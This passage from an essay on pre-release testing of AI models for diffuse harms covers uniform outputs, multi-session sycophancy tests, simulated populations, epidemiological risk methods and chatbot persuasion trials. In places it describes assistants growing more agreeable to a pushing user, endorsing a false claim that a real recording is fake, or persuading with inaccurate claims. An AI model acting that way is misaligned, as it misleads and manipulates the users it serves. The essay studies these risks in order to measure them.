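| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

So a score above 0.8 often means only that two answers address the same question in a similar style. But the pairs in the last row pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so shared topic and style explain only part of the effect. The last row comes from a setting meant to increase variety, and the figures on the default settings were at least as high.

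The original study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in the answers of 25 models, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and sorted the 750 answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers that the original team shared with them, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little. If two people each put this request to one of the 15 models, picked at random, both would get a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). Time was, however, among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

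Nobody knows what share of the metaphors would compare time to a river if people wrote them. It might be high, because people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but dropped the data because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. This is the moving baseline problem again, since human text for comparison gets harder to find as machine-made text spreads. The planning board presumably has letters on file from before chatbots that it can use as a baseline.

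Researchers also disagree about how to make answers more varied, which affects how a release test should work. In the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, Jiang and colleagues concluded that variety needs changes to training. Their current version treats training as one part of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt can make quite a difference. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of how widely the answers spread more than tripled, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about a third. The effective number of ideas, which reflects how evenly the answers use them, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be chance. (Two equally common ideas count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.) Some of the gain may therefore be in phrasing. A tester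 should run the product with the system prompt it will have on release, and should count ideas as well as measure embeddings. Otherwise a developer could get a better score by making the same few arguments sound different.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with scores from models used as automated graders. The models' scores tracked the human ratings less closely when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Developers use such graders in training, so if a grader scores one of five equally good letters higher than the rest, the next model will learn to write that one.

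Testing a set of outputs together covers only part of one of the three harms in the planning board's story, the pollution of the information supply with uniform text. Varied falsehoods would score as well as varied truths. Whether similar answers lead to similar public writing and thought is also unproved. The study repeated identical requests, whereas people start from different ones, edit what a chatbot gives them and discard some of it. A better test for the board's case would be to invent 500 residents with different jobs, homes and objections, have the chatbot write a letter for each, and compare the set with the letters on file. This would be feasible before release and would probably have given a warning, but it would not show how many similar letters it takes before the staff stop reading them properly.

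### Following one user over many sessions

A trajectory is a user's exchanges with a system over time, together with the changes that accompany them. Anthropic's longer election tests use simulated users but grade each conversation pass or fail. A trajectory test would run over many sessions and score the direction of change.

The tester first chooses between a scripted and a simulated user. A scripted user sends the same messages whatever the assistant replies, which makes runs easy to compare but rules out feedback. A simulated user, played by another model, reacts to the replies, so feedback can develop, but the simulator's own tendencies affect the results. The tester then scores every session on a specific measure, such as how far the assistant endorses the user's account of a quarrel or how often it offers another explanation. In an invented example, agreement on a five-point scale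 starts at 3.0 and rises by 0.04 per session. Each session looks much like the one before, yet 25 sessions later the score is 4.0. To find out whether the assistant's memory of earlier sessions caused the rise, the tester repeats a scripted run with memory switched off. If agreement rises just as much, the later messages in the script were probably easier to agree with.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) makes the fullest case for such tests. Its Trajectory Neglect Thesis is that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant may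 learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more and more of them.

They give three reasons for the neglect. Such harm is hard to notice because a slow loss of willingness to consider other views leaves no record that can be copied and inspected, as a dangerous answer does. It is also hard to attribute. If a user becomes isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Finally, it is hard to measure because the researcher has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

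Li and colleagues draw the mechanism from a comparison with social media. In one study they cite, users whose expressions of moral outrage got positive feedback were more likely to express outrage later. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot's design could strengthen this kind of feedback loop, because it writes replies to fit the user instead of choosing among existing posts, and users tell it in words why they disliked its last suggestion. It may also remember what users said in a conversation about work and use it in one about their marriage.

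They are just as careful not to assume that repetition is harmful, since it also teaches and supports people, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A change in a user is evidence of harm only if the researcher has specified a bad outcome and examined how it relates to the use. The evidence they report from studies of people is mixed. A three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company. A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effect of those differences. People who used the chatbot more did fare worse, but they chose how much to use it, so this does not show that the chatbot was the cause.

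The thesis is convincing as a point about inference. Finding no unacceptable reply in a sample is poor evidence about a year of daily use, and a longer sample does not help if the tester grades only the last answer. The thesis does not estimate how common or serious such harms are, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. The main objection they consider is that these studies cost a lot and could delay useful products. They answer that the evidence should match the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less than a personal adviser with a memory.

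Simulated users make the tests cheap and quick, since a year of daily conversations can be run in less than a year. But a model that plays a lonely user may act dependent simply because its instructions or training text suggest that lonely people do. Li and colleagues accept synthetic users for exploring how an assistant behaves, but not as evidence of distress, trust or dependence in people. That distinction seems right. A test can establish before release that an assistant grows more agreeable when a user keeps pushing. The test should use the complete product, because the effects of filters, retrieved documents and other components can compound, as Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*.

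A trajectory test could detect parts of two of the three harms. For lost trust, the tester can check whether the assistant increasingly steers its user away from newspapers, experts or friends. For the liar's dividend, a simulated user could insist over 20 sessions that a genuine recording is fake, and the tester could see whether the assistant comes to agree. The test can't detect uniform text across users, because it follows one user at a time. It also would not prove that real users would change as the simulated one does, or that changes in individuals add up to a change in society. People who have drifted in different directions may correct each other when they talk, or they may stop talking to each other.

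### Auditing the conversations of real users

Some researchers think auditors should look to real users rather than simulations. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that personalisation undermines three assumptions audits usually make: that testers can specify a harm without watching real use, that members of a demographic group experience it the same way, and that it stays the same over time. A user may at first enjoy recommendations of food from their own culture and later find them reductive, though the recommendations have not changed. Cha wants systems in which users and communities can report harm as it happens and say what counts as harm to them.

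This would catch things that scripted users would miss, but it needs real users, so before a full release it could happen only in a staged rollout. Cha also limits the argument to harms that people can recognise in themselves and feel bad about, and someone whose range of sources has slowly narrowed may be content. The audits would also miss people like the engineer, who never used the chatbot. Cha sees another drawback in the related idea of letting the system learn each person's definition of harm through deeper personalisation. Users from marginalised groups would have to do more of the explaining and give up more privacy.

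### Simulated populations

The remaining method simulates people interacting with one another. In an agent-based model, a researcher writes rules for individuals, lets them interact and observes the patterns that result. Social scientists have done this since the 1970s with very simple rules. Today a language model can play each person, with a written persona and a memory of what has happened so far.

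In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a small simulation with 100 agents. Each agent had a short biography and a fixed position on whether governments should regulate advanced AI, on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. A fixed network determined who saw whose posts. As on real platforms, a few agents had many connections and most had few. In each of 15 rounds, the active agents read recent posts from their neighbours and then posted, reposted, replied or did nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 controlled every agent. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 30 times because chance affects every run.

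The study used two measures to test whether an echo chamber would form. The first, assortativity, is a correlation that is 0 when agents interact without regard to position and 1 when they interact only with agents who share their position. The second is the proportion of interactions, weighted by strength, that occur between agents on the same side.

| Version | Assortativity after 15 rounds | Same-side share of interactions |
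| --- | --- | --- |
| Network with the least initial clustering by position | 0.142 | 46% |
| Network with slightly more clustering | 0.247 | 54% |
| Network with the most clustering | 0.287 | 54% |
| Second network, with feeds of 10 posts instead of 5 | 0.277 | 57% |

A small increase in the initial connections between like-minded agents turned mostly cross-party talk into mostly same-side talk. Longer feeds strengthened the effect. Changing how much the agents remembered or how often they were active made no significant difference.

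A developer could adapt this before a release by giving some of the accounts to the new model, or giving every agent access to it, and comparing the outcome with runs that use the old one. The planning board would be easy to simulate, with a few agents as staff, several hundred as residents, and a rising share of letters from the chatbot. Simulation is the only one of these methods that can in principle represent all three harms, because it can include the officials who stop believing letters and the politician who denies a real video. The researcher can also run the same society again without the chatbot to see what would have happened. The echo-chamber study measures none of the three harms, and because its agents' positions were fixed, it could not have shown anyone losing trust.

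Ye and colleagues built the simulation to make a point about reliability, and their other experiment supports it more strongly. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When the researchers wrote the persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, cooperation fell by 76 percentage points with one model. The gap was about as large with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and roughly 36 points with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was only one point with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who used only that model would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

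### Whether simulated people behave like people

A stable simulation can still be wrong about people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate interacting people, and examined how the researchers had checked their results. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to the authors, to paid raters or to another language model. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. (One person did all the coding, as they acknowledge.)

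They judge a simulation by its operational validity, meaning whether its results are accurate enough for its intended purpose. Many of the objective checks fail this standard because they test the wrong thing. A researcher who wants to know how a feed algorithm affects a platform may show that the simulated posts read like real ones, but needs to show that the agents share, reply and form connections as people do after seeing the same posts. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes swayed later voters, as they do in real life, but the agents followed earlier votes more than people had. A forecast of how fast distrust spreads among such agents would have the same error.

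A related problem is that a simulation may reproduce a known result because that result was in the model's training data. Several of the reviewed studies simulated the spread of misinformation, so they come closest to testing for pollution. One found that fake political news travels faster than other fake news, in line with earlier research. But the model was probably trained on that research, so the simulation may have only reproduced it. For a release test, a lack of relevant training data is a worse problem. Larooij and Törnberg warn that models become erratic in settings unlike anything in their training data, and a society's response to a new kind of system is such a setting.

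The uniformity that set-level tests detect also makes simulated populations less accurate. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), simulated agents tend towards an "average persona", and most studies that measured variation found less of it than in human populations. A version of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how losing variation can change the outcome. Suppose each of 100 people stops trusting videos once a certain number of the others have stopped, and this threshold is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first person stops unprompted, which leads the second to stop, and so on until nobody trusts videos. The average threshold is 49.5. If 100 simulated people all have a threshold of 50, their average is almost the same, but they all keep trusting videos because none of them will stop until 50 others have.

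In an earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reported that most of the studies they reviewed relied on a single run, and attributed the lack of proper checks to cost. Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to skip these checks. In their example, 100 agents make 100,000 calls to a model, which costs about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. At that price, 30 runs of each of 20 variations would cost $3,000. Agents with long memories would cost more, but still little compared with building the model.

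Nobody seems to have answered the critique point by point, but some researchers have worked on the problem it describes. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose validating simulated agents in two stages. They first adjusted their agents until they reproduced the human behaviour in two well-known psychology papers, and only then used them to predict the outcome of new conditions. One of the results to reproduce was that people punish wrongdoers at their own expense partly to show that they can be trusted. The agents needed both individual personas and an ability to reason about what others think to reproduce it. This order is sensible because experiments with people can then show whether the predictions are wrong. The method suits small laboratory situations better than a loss of trust that takes ten years.

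*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) describes a more direct check that compared agents with the real X users they were imitating. Instructions alone often did not make an agent realistic enough, so it needed further training on real data. The English agents resembled the real users much more closely than the German ones did, and the paper warns against using agents in settings where they have not been checked. A developer that releases one model in a hundred countries would therefore need many separate checks.

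Ye and colleagues consider the more radical view that simulations should only suggest hypotheses, since language models aren't people. They reply that others already use simulations to test public health measures and platform rules, so it is better to say how strong the evidence is. A result that holds when the wording, network and model change deserves more weight than one that doesn't, but less than an experiment with people. This is reasonable, but agreement among models is weaker support than it looks, because if different models give similar answers to open questions, they may also misrepresent human behavior in the same ways.

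The objection that agents are not people does not apply when the actors being studied are AI systems, because a test can use the real systems. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect such systems to gather news, run archives and evaluate research with little human direction, often relying on one another, and argue that evaluation has to change as a result. A developer could put its unreleased model on a mock news network with its competitors' current models, plant one false report, and count how many of them repeat it and how many check it first. This would give direct evidence about how AI systems could pollute the information supply, although the tester would still have to guess which systems will be in use a year later and how many people will read what they write.

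## What epidemiology offers for weak and widespread exposures

Public health officials regularly estimate how many people will be exposed to a hazard and how a small amount of it will affect them. Epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations, has methods for studying diffuse exposure, which is contact with a possible cause of harm that is weak for each person but reaches a large population. Low-level radiation and air pollution are the usual examples. These methods can show that an exposure harms thousands of people without identifying them, so they are an obvious starting point for measuring non-attributable harm from AI.

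### The four steps of the Red Book

The standard procedure in the United States comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after a decade of quarrels over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, recounts how federal agencies got wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions. The Red Book divides the work into four steps:

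1. Hazard identification asks whether a substance causes a particular health effect at all.
2. Dose-response assessment asks how the probability of the effect changes with the amount of exposure.
3. Exposure assessment asks how much of the substance people meet, before or after any regulation.
4. Risk characterisation describes the nature of the resulting risk and often its size, including the uncertainty.

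The calculation for the slanted chatbot and the ballot measure was a risk characterisation with invented inputs. It assumed the hazard, the dose-response figure and the exposure. The third step can estimate exposure under controls that do not exist yet, so an assessor does not have to wait until the harm has happened.

The Red Book also separates risk assessment, which means estimating the harm, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it given costs, politics and public concern. The committee blamed some of the controversy of the 1970s on blurring the two kinds of judgement. According to Bogen, release decisions for AI models have the same problem, because outsiders often can't tell how far a developer's choice of test determined the conclusion in advance.

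### Counting cases without identifying victims

A cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, so a doctor cannot tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the radiation. Researchers establish the harm by comparing groups. Much of what they know comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose doses they can estimate from where each person was and what shielded them. In 2007 Dale Preston and colleagues reported on about 17,400 cancers among some 105,000 people over four decades. They estimated that radiation had caused about 850 of these, or about 11% of the cancers among people who had received more than a very small dose. The evidence that radiation caused roughly that many is strong because cancer rates rose steadily with dose.

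The calculation behind such statements starts from the relative risk, *RR*, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If the exposure reaches a proportion *p* of the population, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without it is the population attributable fraction:

PAF = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

If an exposure with a relative risk of 1.05 reaches 60% of people in a country of 100 million, and 1% of unexposed people fall ill, there will be 400,000 cases among the 40 million unexposed people and 630,000 among the 60 million exposed people. Without the exposure, the exposed group would have had 600,000 cases. The exposure therefore accounts for 30,000 of the 1,030,000 cases, or 2.9%.

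For one exposed patient, the chance that the exposure caused the illness is 30,000 out of 630,000, or 4.8%. (The general formula is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*.) A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would look for a chance above 50%, which means a relative risk above 2. All 630,000 exposed patients would therefore lose their cases, including the 30,000 whom the exposure made ill.

Both percentages depend on assumptions. If the exposure brings forward some illnesses that would have happened anyway, it has contributed to more than 30,000 cases, much as a fifth chatbot adds to a backlog that four had already caused. The formula also treats the relative risk as causal, but a value as small as 1.05 could come from an unnoticed difference between exposed and unexposed people. Heavy users of chatbots, for example, may be more interested in politics to begin with.

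Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, pointed out in the 1980s that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at large risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each had a very low chance of having an affected child, but there were so many of them that they had about half of the affected children. The same thing happens with the attributable fraction:

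| Share of population exposed | Relative risk | Share of all cases due to the exposure | Chance that an exposed person's case is due to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.05 | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.0% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9% | 90% |

The exposure in the first row causes the most cases, but a search for clear individual victims would miss it. Cases like those in the last row are the easiest to notice and prove, and they are the kind a developer looks at when it investigates only its worst conversations. Rose also saw that measures against exposures like the first are unpopular because they offer each person almost nothing, even though they can help the population a great deal. A small correction to a chatbot's political lean would be such a measure, since no user would notice the benefit.

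### Which curve to assume at low doses

At high doses, ionising radiation damages DNA and causes cancer. Below a few hundred millirem, as Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains, it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Regulators still have to set rules for those doses, so they extend the high-dose results downwards with an assumption about the shape of the curve. The linear no-threshold model assumes that extra risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

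extra risk = *b* × dose.

A threshold model assumes that the extra risk is zero up to some dose *T* and *b* × (dose − *T*) above it.

Suppose a million people each receive 100 millirem, the annual US limit for a member of the public. A common estimate is that 100,000 millirem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by five percentage points. On the linear model, the dose will therefore kill 50 of the million, but if there is a threshold anywhere above 100 millirem, it will kill nobody. Roughly 200,000 of these people will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 400 either way. No study of the million could distinguish 50 deaths from none, so the estimated death toll depends on which curve is assumed.

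The National Research Council expected this problem. It used the term "inference guideline" for an agency's advance choice of a method for inferring human risk from inadequate data, and gave the choice of low-dose curve as an example. It recommended that agencies state these choices clearly and apply them uniformly. Agencies said they wanted guidelines partly to avoid arguing the same general question again for every substance.

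Writing a default down makes it easier to criticise, but also easier to change by decree. National and international scientific bodies have repeatedly endorsed the linear model, as did the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2021, when it rejected petitions arguing that low doses may even be beneficial. In May 2025 an executive order directed the commission to reconsider. Bogen writes that the order cited no supporting evidence and was meant to clear the way for more nuclear power. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the commission proposed in July 2026 to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but retain the maximum doses. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards.

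If the linear model is right, doses under the limit also do harm, so the old requirement saved lives, though nobody could identify whose. It had no benefit if harm begins only at a threshold above the limit. Industry has an interest in the second view, but that doesn't make it false. Because better data at 100 millirem are so hard to get, much of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. Bogen writes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and the calculation above supports this for small doses.

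For ozone and carbon monoxide, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, has adequate data on health effects at the levels people breathe, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from higher levels. For other toxic air pollutants, the data have typically come from exposures much higher than everyday ones. It helps to ask whether a study of media or AI measured effects at everyday levels of exposure or at much higher ones.

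### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

A 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand follows much the same steps for news instead of chemicals. They examined how far misinformation on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, a later abstract (Allen, 2025), reports that the work covered experiments with 18,725 people in total, 13,206 links about vaccines, and about 233 million US users.

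MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method, which began with randomised experiments. The researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some true and some false, and measured whether they still intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for one's health reliably predicted lower intention to get vaccinated. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, and combined each prediction with Facebook's count of users who had seen the link.

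CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The flagged links did more harm per view, but they got only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. One newspaper story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination got 54.9 million views.

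The doctor had died, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. A fact-checker who judged links one at a time had little reason to flag it, so this is a measured example of harm from content that passes inspection. The link got nearly 270 times as many views as the average link, which got about 204,000. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas persuasiveness rarely varies that much.

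Some of the estimates are weaker than they look. People give a headline more attention in a paid survey than when they scroll past it, and the experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than vaccinations. The estimates may also give too much weight to repeated exposure. The figure for flagged links is about what simple addition would give: false claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points in the experiments, and 8.7 million views at that rate, spread over 233 million users, come to 0.056 points. If the researchers added up the unflagged links in the same way, they counted someone's tenth worrying headline as much as the first, which would make the estimate of 2.28 points too high.

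Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen's rough estimate that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated without the unflagged content. That estimate depends on all of the assumptions holding, but the conclusion that unflagged links did more damage than flagged ones requires much weaker assumptions. Even if the study overstated the effect of the unflagged links tenfold, they would still have done more than four times as much damage.

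### Trials of persuasion by chatbots

For AI, researchers have measured the effect of a dose far better than exposure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, their agreement moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points.

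*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared newer models with expert human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive than every group. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the best-coached debaters. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as likely to persuade people as accurate ones.

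These results allow a rough dose-response curve with claims as the dose. The restricted model moved opinion by about 9.7 points and the unrestricted ones by about 13.9, so the first 12 claims added about 0.8 points each and the next 25 added less than 0.2 each. A straight line from zero to the higher result would predict 4.5 points for 12 claims, less than half the measured 9.7. A linear model would therefore understate the effect of low doses here, whereas its critics in the radiation dispute say it exaggerates harm at low doses. The restricted model was also slower and briefer, so the number of claims may not explain all of the difference between the models.

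Most of the effect wears off:

| Trial and outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British adults and GPT-4o, agreement with a policy | One month | 36–42% |
| US adults and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants | Five weeks | About 38% (13 points fell to 5) |
| British adults and newer models, agreement with a policy | 5–10 months | About 14% (12.9 points fell to 1.9) |
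| British adults and Claude Opus 4.6, donation to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The second row comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The same participants also answered two related questions, and about 57% of the effect remained when all three were averaged. How durable persuasion appears therefore depends partly on which questions researchers ask.

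Decay limits how much harm repeated conversations can add up to. About 14% of the effect remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have remained if only 40% had survived each month. The trials used different models and people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If someone has one such conversation a month for a year and the effects add, a steady loss of 60% a month makes the total after the twelfth conversation 1.7 times the effect of one, and further conversations hardly raise it. If each effect instead falls to 40% of its original size after a month and then settles at 14%, the total is 2.8 times the effect of one and still rising.

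Whether the effects add up is less certain. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits generally accept both that the effects of partisan media fade quickly and that they accumulate over many exposures. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, gives some support to the second idea. It found signs that a large enough volume of political content eventually persuades, even when it comes from creators whom viewers trust less. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the creators were human.

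The choice of outcome also matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask nearly 15,000 people to sign real petitions. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A developer that tests only for changed opinions could miss a model that is very good at getting people to act, just as a toxicologist who looks only for cancer could miss birth defects.

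### The missing exposure term

All these participants had agreed to take part, most of them for pay. Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot if they merely came across one. They advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the same advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. A five-point effect among people who talk to the chatbot becomes 0.04 points when averaged over everyone who sees the advertisement.

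Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign videos. The video figure assumes that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would lower the cost of a vote won by video to about $7. They made no such reduction for chatbots. They acknowledge that both choices are debatable. The cost comparison depends on these choices, but the finding that a chatbot persuades about as well as a video once people engage with it does not.

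Low uptake protects the public from a campaign that has to recruit its audience, but not from a slant in a general-purpose assistant, which people use unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2026 trials against experts, note that hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week, including about politics. But an assistant that answers a question about a ballot measure usually has no instructions to win the user over. The persuasion trials therefore measured a strong dose that few people receive, while everyday use gives very many people a weak one. As with the toxic air pollutants, applying the trial results to ordinary use requires assuming a dose-response curve.

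A developer could narrow the gap before release by drawing questions from its logs of what people asked the previous model, having the new model answer them with its normal instructions, and testing those answers on people. The logs would also provide the kind of exposure figures that Allen, Watts and Rand had to get from Facebook. The study would still miss an effect as small as the one in the ballot measure example, but it would put an upper limit on the effect's size. Multiplying that limit by actual use would show whether an undetected effect could reach up to a thousand people or up to a million.

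### Whether the harm is overstated

Some researchers think the whole concern is exaggerated, and their argument is mainly about exposure. Ceren Budak and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that most of it reaches a small fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. They wanted platforms and researchers to concentrate on that fringe. A year earlier, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had similarly argued that making false content cheaper to produce with generative AI would change little, because such content was already plentiful and demand for it was limited. They also expected personalised misinformation to have little effect.

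Ullrich Ecker and colleagues took the opposite view in *Nature* the same year, arguing that misinformation is a real threat to democracy. One of their examples was the false belief in widespread fraud at the 2020 US presidential election. This example is a problem for anyone who relies on averages, because the crowd that attacked the US Capitol was such a tiny share of the population that it would barely have affected a survey of average opinion. Budak and colleagues could fairly reply that this is why they want attention on the fringe.

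The evidence partly supports each side. The 0.05 points for flagged links fit the view that outright falsehoods reach few people, and the 0.4 points for personalisation fit what Simon, Altay and Mercier expected. But the same method, applied to the same platform over the same three months, gave 2.28 points for unflagged links. The answer therefore depends heavily on the Red Book's first step, identifying the hazard. If the hazard is false content, the critics are mostly right about its average effect, but if it is any content that leaves people with a wrong impression, true or not, exposure is large. The argument about limited demand also applies poorly to assistants, because a user who asks about vaccine safety wants an answer and will read the one the assistant gives.

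Deciding what the unexposed person does instead is a further complication. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that one should always ask what a chatbot is being compared with. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a ballot measure may read a careful guide to it, or a leaflet from one of the campaigns. A slightly slanted answer does harm if it replaces the guide, but may do good if it replaces the leaflet. The relative risk can therefore be below 1, which an assessment cannot detect if it assumes the user would otherwise have read nothing.

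A more basic objection is that risk assessment is the wrong tool. Bogen quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who saw it as a "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" that tries to be precise about things that can't be precise. He thought constantly refining the numbers could become a permanent reason to put off action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. She also quotes Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, who thought the numbers were imperfect but better than nothing, provided that officials didn't use them as an excuse to ignore the public.

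Nader's worry is reasonable in this field, because a developer could commission persuasion trials for years and always find the exposure data incomplete. The worry is weaker for harms that are not obvious. Nobody noticed a headline they had scrolled past putting them off vaccination, and without the arithmetic the flagged links would still look like the main problem.

### AI and "forever chemicals"

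Bogen compares some AI harms to those of PFAS, the synthetic chemicals known as forever chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed this and later evidence, and the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging, water and blood before independent research caught up decades later. She expects the AI harms to build up in the same way, at low doses and among people whom nobody can identify individually. One of her examples is software that ranks certain job applicants slightly lower every time, which can do as much damage over a career as an outright rejection but is harder to see.

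The comparison is strongest on who holds the evidence. DuPont's staff knew things about exposure and effect that outsiders could not find out. AI developers have the conversation logs, which a study of diffuse harm can hardly do without. The comparison doesn't show that AI is harmful, since someone could have written much the same essay about a technology that turned out to be harmless. PFAS researchers eventually identified cancers and weaker responses to vaccines, but for most of AI's diffuse harms, the first of the four steps is still unfinished.

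Bogen grants that the analogy is imperfect. The number of chemicals is fairly limited and the physics of radiation doesn't change, but new models keep appearing, and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Restricting a system that produces text also raises free-expression questions that restricting a solvent does not.

The instability leaves AI without a fixed dose. A milligram of a chemical is the same every year, but AI models can change without changing names. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were about the same size. That is more than the predicted gain from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Researchers could measure dose in minutes of use, messages or claims, but a dose-response curve fitted to one version may be wrong for the next.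 A pre-release study would at least test the right version, which long-term studies of users will seldom do.

The other difficulty is that few people remain unexposed. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only differences in susceptibility would explain who got it. Calculating relative risk requires an unexposed group. Where most people use chatbots, those who never do are likely to be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, which makes them a bad comparison group.

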